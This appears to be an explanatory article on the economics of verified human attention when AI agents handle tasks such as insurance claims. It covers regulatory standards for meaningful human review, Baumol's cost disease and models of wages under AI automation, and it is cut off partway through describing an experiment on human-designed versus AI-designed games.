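# Verified human attention as a scarce and priced good in economies of AI agents

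## What is bought when a person looks at a case

Verified human attention is time that an identifiable person spends on a case, with credible evidence that they spent it. People have long paid for it under other names, such as an auditor's signature or a doctor's second opinion. It has become a subject of its own because AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, now do much of the work that used to accompany it. One agent can file an insurance claim and another can decide it. When the decision costs cents, the time of a person who reads the file and answers for the result stands out as a separate item with its own price. Firms sell some of that time, laws guarantee some of it, and much of the rest goes to people willing to wait.

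The running example is an invented case. A pipe leaks under a kitchen sink, and the policyholder claims $600 for damage to the floor. The insurer's AI classifies the damage as slow seepage, which the policy excludes, and refuses the claim. The policyholder believes the pipe burst that week and wants the insurer to look again.

The insurer can run the same AI a second time, send the file to a different AI, or give it to a person. A second AI check costs $0.20. A claims adjuster needs half an hour at $40 an hour, so human review costs $20. The relative price of human review is therefore 100 AI checks.

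Running the same AI again can catch a random error, but the second run will probably repeat an error that comes from how the model interprets stained floorboards. A different AI may interpret them differently, and a disagreement between the two would at least be a warning. Agreement is harder to interpret. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems' blind spots correlate. The argument is theoretical, and how strongly two particular systems' errors on kitchen floors correlate would have to be measured.

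The adjuster makes mistakes too, though perhaps different ones. Unlike either AI, she can lose her job over a bad decision. So the extra $19.80 may buy a more accurate answer or a person who is accountable for it, but it buys very little if she never opens the photographs.

### Why attention is scarce

Herbert Simon set out the basic argument in a 1971 essay, excerpted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). He started with his neighbors' rabbits, which eat lettuce, so a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, and so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. Simon suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. In the insurance case,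 reading the file costs $20, while sending the plumber's report costs almost nothing.

Organizations tend to overlook the attention people need to read what they are sent. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes Simon's example of a Foreign Office whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with line printers of much greater capacity. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials, including the minister, could read the additional messages.

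In that story people still wrote every dispatch, so their working hours limited how many could be sent. AI agents remove that limit because they produce the material and send it themselves. The policyholder's agent can attach forty pages of policy wording and comparable cases to his complaint, then send a revised version the next morning, for a few cents. An adjuster who works eight hours can still do only sixteen half-hour reviews.

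AI can also work on the reader's side. Simon's rule was that a new information-processing unit lowers the demand on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces. Software that adds a ten-page analysis to every file would fail this test, however good the analysis. Software that condenses the forty pages to one would pass, but an adjuster who reads only that page sees only what the software selected. If the summary describes the damage as seepage, she may spend her half hour confirming the original mistake.

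### What "verified" can mean

Suppose the insurer upholds the refusal in a second letter to the policyholder and adds that a member of staff has reviewed the case. That could mean that a person was present, that the person paid attention to the case, or that the person was competent to judge it and accountable for the result.

Presence is the easiest to supply. An employee opens the file and fifteen seconds later presses the button that upholds the refusal. The computer log is proof that a person was there. At $40 an hour, those fifteen seconds cost about 17 cents, less than the second AI check, even if the insurer's accounts show a $20 review. This is nominal review, meaning review recorded as human in which the person gave the case little or no attention.

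Data protection authorities require more than a person's presence. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, treats a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies machine-generated profiles without actually influencing the result. UK law on the use of personal data in law enforcement is similar. Its provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended with full effect from February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement."

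Attending to a case involves more than logging in. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who discussed Simon's paper with him in 1971, divided attention into a series of operations, which Caulfield lists. A person has to notice what deserves attention, keep it in view, interpret it, choose a response, carry it out, and learn from the result. Fifteen seconds is too short for most of these steps.

A person can attend closely to a case and still lack the competence to judge it or the power to act on it. The insurer might give the file to a temporary worker who reads every page and studies the photographs for the full half hour, but has never been taught how a burst pipe marks a floor. A recording of his screen would confirm that he attended to the case, but his opinion adds little. Or he might be able to tell the difference, but have no power to act on his judgment because his job allows him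 only to add a note to the file.

Something like this happened in Britain in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize school grades. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as an example of symbolic human involvement.

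A person can also be answerable for a case without giving it any attention. A senior adjuster may have her name printed on every refusal letter, and face the regulator if too many refusals turn out wrong, without ever opening a particular policyholder's file. This arrangement has some value because it gives her a reason to care how the system performs, but it does not give the policyholder half an hour of anyone's time.

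European law now requires more than one of these things. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires human participation to be meaningful. For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act also requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, as *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for EU institutions, likewise puts expertise, authority and time for review under separate headings, so an organization can meet one requirement and fail another. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A bare statement that a person reviewed the case is therefore weak evidence of attention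 and weaker evidence of competence.

Even a reviewer who is present, attentive and qualified can be wrong, and seeing an AI's answer can make her errors more likely. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were incorrect, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among those with experience. Psychologists call this tendency to trust a machine's output too readily automation bias. Verified attention is therefore evidence about how someone reached a decision, but it doesn't establish that the decision is right.

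"Verified" also has a use in law that is easy to confuse with this one. Under an AI Act rule quoted in a Council of Europe document, nobody may act on certain identifications by an AI system until at least two competent people have "separately verified" them. In that rule people verify the machine's result, whereas in verified human attention somebody else needs evidence about the people. McGurk and Khachaturov, in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026), make a related distinction between proof that a person took part and proof of who bears the risk.

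### Oversight, review and appeal

People also use "a human in the loop" to describe activities that differ in what the person looks at and who assigns the work.

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can correct or stop it. A shop assistant who watches a row of self-checkout tills does this on a small scale. She closes a till that charges the wrong prices but does not add up every customer's basket. At the insurer, a manager might notice that refusals for water damage have doubled in a week and pause the system, and she could do that job well without ever seeing the $600 claim.

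In human review, a person examines one output or decision and has the power to change it. A pharmacist does this when she checks a prescription that the software has flagged. The adjuster does it when she opens the kitchen-floor file, whether she received it because the insurer reviews every tenth refusal or because somebody complained.

An appeal is a request by the affected person that a decision be examined again, as when a driver contests a fine triggered by a traffic camera. A person or an AI may do the second examination. An insurer could respond to a policyholder's appeal by running a different AI on the file and sending him the outcome, without any human review. Data protection law distinguishes appeal from human review. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the body that helps London's councils with technology, lists separate rights to obtain human intervention, to express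 one's views and to contest the decision. Under the UK GDPR, these rights apply to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

The meaning of "oversight" is not settled. The EDPS defines it broadly enough to include both monitoring a system and evaluating its individual decisions. Under that definition, a firm with one manager watching a dashboard and a firm with fifty adjusters reading files can both report human oversight, although only the second firm gives policyholders a chance that a person will read their file.

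The costs also differ. The firm first pays for oversight as part of running the system. If the manager earns $40 an hour and the AI decides 400 claims an hour, her time adds ten cents to each claim. The insurer can recover this by raising all its customers' premiums slightly, and few will notice.

Review is not spread as thinly across cases, because each one takes its own half hour. The insurer pays the $20 if it includes review in the service or if the law requires it to. It could also charge the customer. A policyholder who cares only about the money would gain on average from paying a $20 fee whenever the chance of reversal exceeds one in thirty, because a reversal is worth $600. If the insurer pays for the review, it loses $20 when the refusal is upheld and $620 when it is reversed. Unless a wrongful refusal would also cost it something, through a penalty or a lost customer, the insurer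 has little financial reason to pay for attention that might change the decision.

A policyholder who appeals spends his own unpaid time, or a few cents if his AI agent writes the letter. The insurer pays for any review it carries out. If the dispute goes to court, the public pays for much of the judge's time, and the parties' fees cover some of it. A firm that saves money on review can therefore pass part of the cost to taxpayers. The EDPS's checklist covers training, workloads and appeal routes, but not who should pay.

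### A purchase the buyer cannot inspect

The policyholder who pays for a human review cannot judge, even afterwards, whether it was of the right quality or was needed at all. Economists call this kind of purchase a credence good, and car repair is another example. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes, before they buy it, and an experience good, such as wine, once they have tried it.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) credits the first two categories to Phillip Nelson and the third to Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who added it in 1973. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) repeats the familiar advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk of your car, so that you can at least see that he replaced something. Half an hour of reading leaves no such part to inspect, and an insurer can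 send the same letter after a careful review as after a fifteen-second one. The policyholder has the same problem with the cheaper check, because expert services remain credence goods when AI supplies them, as in the markets studied in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025).

The other economic idea, cost disease, concerns the $20 itself. William Baumol and William Bowen described it in 1966. Four musicians need three hours of labor between them to play a 45-minute Schubert quartet, and no invention has reduced that time. Their pay must still rise somewhat with wages in industries where an hour of work produces more every year, so live music becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

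New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes the quartet passage from the book *Performing Arts*. The book traces the problem to the nature of the product, since the audience at a live performance is paying for the performer's labor. A claims review may not work the same way. If the policyholder wants a person to read his file and answer for the decision, the adjuster's half hour is the product, just as the quartet's 45 minutes are. If he only wants the right answer about the pipe, her time is one way of producing it, and a better tool could cut the half hour to five minutes or replace her.

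## Why human time grows dearer relative to AI, and when it does not

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) extended the argument of the previous year's book about musicians to the whole economy. Baumol again distinguished work by whether buyers are paying for the labor itself. People who buy air conditioners don't care how many hours of work went into them, so the manufacturer can cut those hours. In teaching, people treat the amount of labor as a measure of quality, and they worry when a class grows to 50 pupils. Output per hour can therefore rise year after year in a factory, but only occasionally in a classroom. Baumol regarded this as a difference of degree. For example, a jet saves a professor days of travel when she flies from New York to California to give a lecture, although the lecture takes as long as ever.

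### Baumol's two sectors

The model has a stagnant sector, in which output per hour never changes, and a progressive sector, in which it grows at a constant rate r. If L₁ and L₂ are the hours of labor in the two sectors, their outputs at time t are

Y₁ = aL₁

Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt)

Here a and b are constants, and e^(rt) stands for compound growth. Both sectors pay the same wage, W = W₀e^(rt), because workers can move. If faucet factories raise their pay and insurers do not, adjusters leave for the factories until the insurers follow. Baumol ignored all costs except labor, so the cost of one unit is the wage bill divided by output:

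C₁ = WL₁/Y₁ = W₀e^(rt)/a

C₂ = WL₂/Y₂ = W₀/b

Wages rise in both sectors, but output per hour rises only in the progressive sector, where it offsets the wage increase and keeps the unit cost constant. In the stagnant sector, the unit cost rises without limit.

Suppose a factory worker earns $40 an hour and makes four faucets in that time, so each costs $10. An adjuster earns the same and completes two reviews an hour, so each costs $20. If the factory worker's output grows 2% a year, it reaches eight faucets an hour after about 35 years, and both workers then earn $80 an hour. A faucet still costs $10, but a review costs $40, as much as four faucets instead of two, even though the adjuster still completes two reviews an hour.

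The result does not depend on the raise. If wages had stayed at $40, a faucet would cost $5 and a review $20, so a review would still cost as much as four faucets. As long as wages are the same in both sectors, they cancel out of the ratio C₁/C₂, which equals be^(rt)/a.

### How much of the service people still buy

Whether a higher price reduces purchases depends on how incomes change and on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Suppose policyholders buy 1,000 reviews a year. Thirty-five years later their incomes have doubled, so they would buy 2,000 at the old price, but the price of a review relative to faucets has also doubled. If the elasticity is one, the higher price halves that number and they still buy 1,000. If it is two, they buy 500, and if it is one half, they buy about 1,400.

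Baumol worked out the case in which the elasticity is one. People then spend a constant share of their money on the stagnant service, and a constant share of workers provides it. The amount of the service stays the same while the factories' output keeps growing, so the service shrinks toward zero only relative to that output. This relative decline matters for reviews, because if the insurer's AI decides 10,000 claims a year at the start and 20,000 later, the same 1,000 reviews cover 10% of claims and then 5%.

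He also considered a society that keeps the two outputs in proportion, either through subsidies or because people will pay almost anything for the service. If K is the initial ratio of workers in the stagnant sector to workers in the progressive one, the stagnant sector's share of workers at time t is Ke^(rt)/(1 + Ke^(rt)), and the economy grows at the rate r/(1 + Ke^(rt)). If each sector starts with half the workers and r is 2%, output initially grows by 1% a year. After 35 years the stagnant sector employs two thirds of the workers and growth has slowed to about 0.7%. Eventually nearly everyone works there and growth approaches zero. An insurer that promised a human review of every tenth refusal would have the same problem on a small scale, because ten times as many refusals would require ten times as many adjusters.

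In practice, services have fared differently. By 1967 American families were paying rising college fees because good jobs increasingly required a degree. Large stately houses, which needed many servants, had almost disappeared. Makers of fine hand-crafted pottery charged very high prices but, Baumol had heard, still earned little. Some theaters looked likely to need donors, amateurs were taking over part of music and woodworking, and cities paid for schools and police out of taxes.

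Human review could plausibly go each of these ways. A wealthy customer might pay for an insurer that always answers the phone, while someone else might go to a charity's advice desk or a public ombudsman. Others might show the refusal letter to a neighbor who used to work in insurance. Baumol worried that amateurs would be a poor substitute for professionals, and the neighbor also cannot reverse the decision.

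### Three prices of one review

The price of the review can be measured in AI checks, in ordinary goods such as faucets and groceries, or as a share of the buyer's income. It can rise by one measure and fall by another, so anyone who says the review is getting more expensive has to specify the measure.

The table is based on the assumptions that AI checks get ten times cheaper every year and that wages grow 2% a year faster than the prices of ordinary goods. One buyer, the typical earner, makes $40 an hour, like the adjuster, and works 40 hours a week. The other is a retiree whose pension of $400 a week keeps up with prices but not with wages.

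| What one human review costs | Today | After 3 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In AI checks | 100 | about 106,000 | no useful forecast |
| In ordinary goods, at today's prices | $20.00 | $21.22 | $29.72 |
| Share of the typical earner's weekly pay | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Share of the retiree's weekly income | 5.0% | 5.3% | 7.4% |

The price of a human review, measured in AI checks, rises about a thousandfold in three years, almost entirely because the checks get cheaper. A review costs the typical earner half an hour's pay now and will cost her the same in 20 years. For the retiree, it will be 49% more expensive by then. If the government raised his pension in line with wages, the review would take the same share of his income as it does now.

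The most dramatic of these numbers is a poor guide to what the insurer will do. Replacing a human review with an AI check saves the insurer $19.80 today and $21.22 in three years, a 7% increase that comes mostly from the adjuster's raise. Once the check costs 20 cents, lowering its price further adds little to the case for dropping the adjuster, but making it more accurate could add a lot. A very low price matters more for work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as rereading every old claim each time the policy wording changes.

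How fast AI checks will get cheaper is uncertain. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, after three years the human review would cost as much as about 233,000 AI checks.

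*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of Roodman and Bye (2026), reports that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

The average combines a fast early decline with a slower later one. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. Checking a water-damage claim may well be an old capability by now, and the ratio after three years would be about 11,000 if the cost fell 4.7-fold a year.

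Other measurements vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on a harder set. Even the slowest of these rates would raise the ratio from 100 to more than 3,300 in three years.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what an insurer pays for. One reader of the Epoch summary predicts in a comment that costs will fall much more slowly for the combination of retries, supporting software and the person who approves the output before it is used. Another commenter, Nils Lehr, asks how much of the fall reflects AI companies selling at a loss, which investors will not finance forever. The insurer could also forgo the saving and keep paying 20 cents for a check that gets much better each year, in which case the price in AI checks would hardly move.

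The half-hour review can also get shorter. Suppose the adjuster spends twenty minutes finding documents and filling in forms, and ten minutes studying the photographs and deciding. Software that takes over the paperwork cuts the review to ten minutes and its cost to $6.67. If the cost then rises with wages at 2% a year, it takes about 55 years to return to $20, so one good tool can offset decades of cost disease.

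An insurer can get a similar saving dishonestly. As wages rise over 20 years, it can keep the price of a review at $20 by cutting the adjuster's time from thirty minutes to about twenty while still calling it a review. Unless somebody measures the minutes, the cut will appear in the insurer's accounts as higher productivity.

### Prices since 1950

Historical prices fit the broad pattern. *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) compares inflation-adjusted American prices in 1950 and 2016. The price of higher education rose to 5.86 times its 1950 level, and that of elementary and secondary schooling to 5.34 times. Prices for health care and for professional services such as law and accounting more than tripled. Home appliances fell to about a seventh of their 1950 price.

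Cars make a neat comparison because the same object appears on both sides. The price of a new vehicle halved, while the price of car repair rose to 175. A factory can reorganize its assembly line, but a mechanic still has to look under one hood at a time. (Cars also need fewer repairs than they used to, so owners have not felt the whole increase.)

In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2008) used industry data for the whole economy from 1948 to 2001 and found that technologically stagnant sectors clearly had rising relative prices and declining relative output. Baumol had predicted the rising prices, and had predicted the declining output for services whose demand is not very inelastic.

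Schools and hospitals may be expensive for reasons other than cost disease. American public schools spent $2,311 per student in 1950 and $12,673 in 2013, in 2015 dollars. Better teaching does not seem to explain the increase, because 17-year-olds' mathematics scores have not risen with spending since the late 1970s. Helland and Tabarrok attribute the increase to the rising cost of labor, and reject the common view that administrators and lavish facilities are to blame.

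Bryan Caplan accepts their facts but disputes their interpretation. In Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, he argues that governments amplified the effect by spending enormous sums on education and health care. That spending raised demand for teachers and nurses, which raised their wages.

Health care, child care and education have become much more expensive since 1997, even relative to workers' wages (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). The simplest version of the model can't explain this, because if a service takes the same hours as before and its workers get the same raises as everyone else, its price should stay constant as a share of a typical wage. Something else must have contributed, perhaps more staff for each patient or pupil, or faster raises for doctors than for their patients. The constant 1.25% in the table therefore assumes that adjusters' work will take the same hours and that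 their pay will rise as fast as other workers' pay, an assumption that has failed in medicine and education.

A rate of 2% a year may also be too fast for some labor-intensive services. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, puts the gap at between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points a year since 1950 for health care, education and personal services relative to consumer goods. Over 20 years, that would make a review 13% to 29% more expensive relative to ordinary goods, compared with 49% in the example.

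### Whether a richer society can pay

Baumol spent much of his later career arguing that these rising prices are less alarming than they look, most fully in his book *The Cost Disease* (2012). A service becomes relatively expensive because other things have become easier to produce. A society where this happens has more resources than before, so it can keep buying the service and buy more of everything else.

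In the faucet economy, a household that earns $1,600 a week can buy ten reviews for $200 and 140 faucets with the rest. After 35 years it earns $3,200, ten reviews cost $400, and the remaining $2,800 buys 280 faucets. The household gets as many reviews as before and twice as many faucets, even though the price of a review has doubled. For this reason, Helland and Tabarrok call some price increases a sign of success.

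Coey (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. He imagines an economy that produces only houses and computer code, where people want one unit of code with every house. AI makes programmers far more productive and does nothing for builders, so workers move into building until almost everyone works there. Growth falls to zero, as in Baumol's model, but by then people have twice as many houses and twice as much code as at the start. If they were more willing to accept code in place of houses, they could gain much more. Coey adds that a high price encourages people to invent substitutes. Baumol had conceded this about his own favorite example, live performance, for which recordings and broadcasts are close substitutes.

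For a policyholder who only wants the right answer, an AI check is a substitute for human review. As AI checks improve, he may stop wanting human review before it becomes too expensive for him.

Baumol's reply is about what a society can afford in total. It doesn't guarantee that the retiree gets a share of the extra income. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* raises this problem for poorer people when inequality grows.

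### When displaced workers want the remaining jobs

So far the adjuster's wage has risen because factories compete for her. This depends on the sector with fast-growing productivity employing people. A data center employs very few, and if AI takes over the jobs that adjusters could have moved to, insurers no longer have to match raises elsewhere. Former bookkeepers and programmers may also apply to become adjusters. The human time that goes into ordinary goods might then become cheap because AI is so productive.

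Something similar happened to telephone operators when automatic exchanges replaced them between 1920 and 1940. They found other work, but at lower pay, according to research that the economist Alex Imas cites in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

A simple formula shows what the outcome depends on. Let Y be total income, s the share of it that people spend on human work, and L the number of workers. Total wages are then sY, and the average wage is

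w = sY/L

In the interview, Patel says wages have made up roughly 60% of income for hundreds of years. Suppose AI reduces that share to 10% while the number of workers stays the same. If total income grows tenfold, the average wage is 10 × 0.1/0.6 of what it was, a rise of two thirds. If income only doubles, the wage falls by two thirds. The wage stays the same if income grows sixfold, which takes about 90 years at 2% a year and about ten years at 20%.

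In today's money, the adjuster earns $66.67 an hour in the first of these futures, and a review costs $33.33. In the second, she earns $13.33 an hour and a review costs $6.67. If the price of an AI check has fallen to a fiftieth of a cent, even the $6.67 review costs as much as about 33,000 AI checks. Human time can therefore become much more expensive relative to AI while becoming cheaper relative to groceries.

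Human attention would become more affordable for owners of capital, even if wages rise, but not for workers. A worker on the average wage still pays half an hour's pay for the review in either future. Capital owners receive 90% of all income, as profits and rent, instead of 40%, so their income grows 22.5-fold if total income grows tenfold and 4.5-fold if it doubles. In both cases, the share of their income spent on the review falls to about 7% of what it was.

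The objection thus leaves two things to settle, which are how fast income grows and how far s falls.

### Whether spending moves toward people

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects human work to keep a substantial share of the economy. He defines a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them, such as teaching, nursing and hospitality. AI makes other goods cheaper, which raises real incomes. If the things people want as they get richer are mostly relational, spending and jobs move to that sector. The sector also resists automation, so its prices rise, and this cost disease reinforces the shift.

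Imas uses farming as his historical model. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900 and fewer than 2% are now, although people eat at least as much. Machines made food cheap, and people spent what they saved on manufactured goods and later on services. He cites a 2021 study in which Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri attribute more than 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

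Imas also looks at what rich households buy today. In 2022 the top fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the ratio was larger for dining out, entertainment and education. He cites his own experiments on why people want things that others made by hand. He thinks labor's total share of income may well shrink, but claims it will not shrink to nothing.

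The spending data are weaker support than they appear because they don't show why people paid for a human. A family that hired a tutor in 2022 may have wanted a human tutor, or it may have wanted its child to pass algebra when a human tutor was the best way to do that. Once an AI teaches algebra equally well, the family will keep paying for a person only if it wanted a human tutor in the first place.

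Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch, has a different objection, which is that inventors keep giving people new machine-made things to buy. He imagines a Mongolian of the distant past who knows about horses, yogurt, tents and singers. If she had assumed that machines would one day supply unlimited transport and food, she might have predicted that people would spend all their money on singers. People became far richer but still spend a negligible share of their money on singers, because they have so many new machine-made things to buy. Trammell expects AI to speed up the invention of such things, though he told Patel that it could go either way.

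In a comment under Imas's essay, he adds that comparing rich and poor people today cannot settle the matter, because today's billionaires can choose only among today's goods. People in 2060 may be just as rich and also have thousands of products that nobody has invented yet, many of them made without any human labor.

In the essay, Imas replies to a similar historical point. Factories put weavers and potters out of business when most people were still poor and needed a cheap shirt more than a handmade one. He thinks richer people, who already have the shirt, will choose differently. The disagreement is about whether people tire of machine-made goods faster than AI invents new ones. In the interview, Imas says the data needed to settle this do not exist. He would like to ask people what they would pay for a service done entirely by machines, and then for the same service with a person doing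 one part.

In his example, machines do all of a doctor's paperwork and analysis, but the doctor still tells the patient the diagnosis. A claims review could end up similar, with AI agents assembling the evidence and an adjuster spending five minutes on the decision. At $66.67 an hour, those minutes would cost $5.56. The adjuster would be well paid and the review cheap, but each review would take so little of an adjuster's time that insurers would need many more reviews to keep today's adjusters employed.

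### A ceiling on wages

The cost of replacing human time also limits its price. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing capacity, or compute. Suppose α units of compute can replace an hour of a worker's time in the task where she is hardest to replace, and each unit is worth A. Her hourly wage cannot stay above αA, because an employer would then save money by running the AI.

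If a 20-cent check fully replaced the adjuster's half-hour review, nobody would pay her more than 40 cents an hour for reviews. She would not work for that as long as some other task paid better, so human reviews would cease. If insurers still pay $40 an hour for them, either the check is not a full replacement or something else, such as a legal requirement, keeps the adjuster in her job.

Compute cannot fully replace verified human attention, because no amount of it can make it true that a person spent time on the case. Restrepo anticipates this kind of objection. He assumes that enough computing power can make up for a missing "human touch", and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a vastly superior AI doctor because it lacked one. Few would, and a policyholder who wants his $600 would probably also prefer a thousand excellent AI reviews of his claim to one by a tired adjuster.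 The example applies less well when people want accountability. They want a doctor mainly for the cure, but they may want a human judge partly because she has to justify her decision in public.

Restrepo's model leaves some work to people. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without it, and supplementary otherwise. AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold back the rest of the economy. Some supplementary work may remain exclusively human, possibly including customer support and judicial work. These jobs are stable, but their wages don't steadily rise. Wages stay too low to justify using compute instead because so many people are available to do the work.

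In this model, labor's share of income falls to zero in the long run, but total wages never fall below their level before AI. Suppose a group of workers left and set up a zone without AI, where they produced what they used to produce. Competitive markets already arrange production efficiently, so the economy as a whole could not gain from their departure. Their work in the economy with AI must therefore be worth at least as much as their old output, and workers in the model earn what their work is worth.

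In the formula, s goes to zero, but Y grows fast enough to make up for it. The future in which average wages fall by two thirds cannot happen in Restrepo's economy unless something besides labor and compute is scarce. Data center operators might outbid the people in the zone for the land and energy they need, and Restrepo says his argument fails in that case. He expects the damage to be limited because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

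The guarantee does not cover any particular worker either. When AI learns to do the last task that kept a skill scarce, the wage for that skill can drop suddenly. Restrepo finds such drops where algorithms are the limiting factor and compute is plentiful. Where compute is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh focus more on timing in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, human work consists of tasks of varying complexity, and AI automates the simple ones first. Automation makes workers more abundant in the remaining tasks, while investment in machines and buildings makes workers scarcer relative to capital. Wages depend on which process is faster. They can rise forever if there are always more complex tasks to move to and automation is slow enough, but they collapse if human abilities have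 an upper limit and AI reaches it. Wages can fall earlier if a surge of automation outpaces investment, and a shortage of irreplaceable resources makes the decline worse.

This need not contradict Restrepo, because wages might climb for years, fall sharply from their peak and still end above where they started. But an insurer or a court that planned its budget during either the climb or the fall would get the price of human time badly wrong.

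### Anyone's time and an expert's time

All these wages are averages, and a buyer of human attention usually wants a particular person's time. If the insurer needs only a conscientious adult to read the file, anyone who has lost a job to AI could compete for the work, so the price of that attention should follow the average wage closely, down to $6.67 a review in the bad case.

Now suppose the dispute depends on whether a corroded joint could have burst without warning, and the insurer needs a report from a licensed engineer. She charges $150 an hour, so half an hour of her time costs $75. A displaced programmer cannot compete with her next month, because he lacks the training and the license. If AI agents generate more disputes of this kind, her rate could rise even while average wages fall. The number of engineers could also shrink if firms stop hiring the juniors who would have become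 experts.

AI can also erode an expert's advantage. Imas describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether automation removes the easy or the difficult part of a job. Accounting software took over the simple tasks of bookkeeping clerks. The remaining work was more specialized, so fewer people qualified for it and wages rose. Inventory systems took over the harder tasks of warehouse workers, so more people could do the job and wages fell.

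AI could raise or lower the price of a claims adjuster's time. If AI settles the simple claims, adjusters see only the difficult ones, and a review might take an hour of a specialist's time at $60. If AI does the difficult part and explains it well, a newcomer with a week's training could handle the file for much less, but may be unable to tell when the explanation is wrong.

Wong separates skills by how people acquire them. He argues that AI, because it learns from records, cannot acquire skills that people learn only by living through a situation, such as noticing that a student has given up. In his model, cheap AI raises the wage for these skills through cost disease, because people spend more on them and their supply is limited. The wage for ordinary cognitive skill falls at first, as AI takes over routine work, and later recovers. He cites IKEA, which introduced a chatbot in 2021 that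 was resolving about 47% of customer inquiries within two years. The company retrained 8,500 call-center workers as remote interior design consultants.

On this view, much of an adjuster's work is exposed because policies, plumbers' reports and photographs are all records. Interviewing the policyholder about what he saw that week is less exposed. The judgment an adjuster gains from inspecting a few hundred water-damaged kitchens is also less exposed, unless the records include enough of what she noticed there. Wong treats this boundary as permanent, but it holds only as long as nobody finds a way to record the experience itself.

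A license also keeps expert time scarce, because the law forbids people without one to sell the same service. A government could lower the engineer's rate by letting anyone with an approved AI tool sign reports like hers, but a signature would then be weaker evidence that the signer could have spotted a mistake.

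## Whether buyers pay more because a person did it

Cost sets the lowest price at which a firm will keep selling human time, but whether anyone buys at that price depends on why they want a person. An adjuster's half hour costs $20, for example, but an insurer that offers human reviews at that price will sell none if every policyholder is content with the 20-cent automated check.

Some policyholders have an instrumental reason to pay more for a human adjuster. They think a person is more likely to be right about a claim, or they want someone who can lose her job over a bad decision. They would switch to AI if it became more accurate and its maker paid for its mistakes. Others have an intrinsic reason, because they care that a person did the work. A man with a ruined kitchen floor may feel that somebody ought to hear him out, even if the answer is the same. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) lists explanations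 for this kind of preference in art, including the maker's effort, an authentic link to the maker and the presence of a human mind. A third reason is status, which depends on other people going without. A bank's customer may enjoy having a personal adviser partly because most customers get a chatbot.

The human premium is the extra buyers pay for something because a person made or did it, when quality is equal. If a patient pays more for a human surgeon because the surgeon operates better than a robot, that extra is for quality and is not part of the premium.

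McGurk and Khachaturov sort work that people value for its human character into relational presence (a therapist), aesthetic provenance (a potter) and accountability (a licensed engineer). A claims review mostly provides accountability, with a little relational presence if the adjuster talks to the policyholder.

### Games designed by people and by AI

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) uses a small market to test whether people design better products than AI, and whether buyers pay more when a person took part in the design. Conlon and Schwardmann ran three studies with 1,025 Americans and more than 1,600 computer games, and registered their plans in advance.

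In Study 1, 296 participants each designed three games. A participant started with a plain game, such as falling blocks, and sent an AI coding agent three rounds of requests for changes, playing the new version after each round. For the AI-only games, a language model wrote a single message describing a better game, and the same coding agent built it. The language model could not play or revise the result, which gave the human designers an advantage.

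The same participants then became buyers. Each tried somebody else's game and stated the most she would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A computer drew a random price. If the price was below her figure, she paid the price and played that game. Otherwise she paid nothing and played the plain one. Her figure affected whether she bought but not the price, so she had no reason to understate it. The human designer received the stated figure as a bonus.

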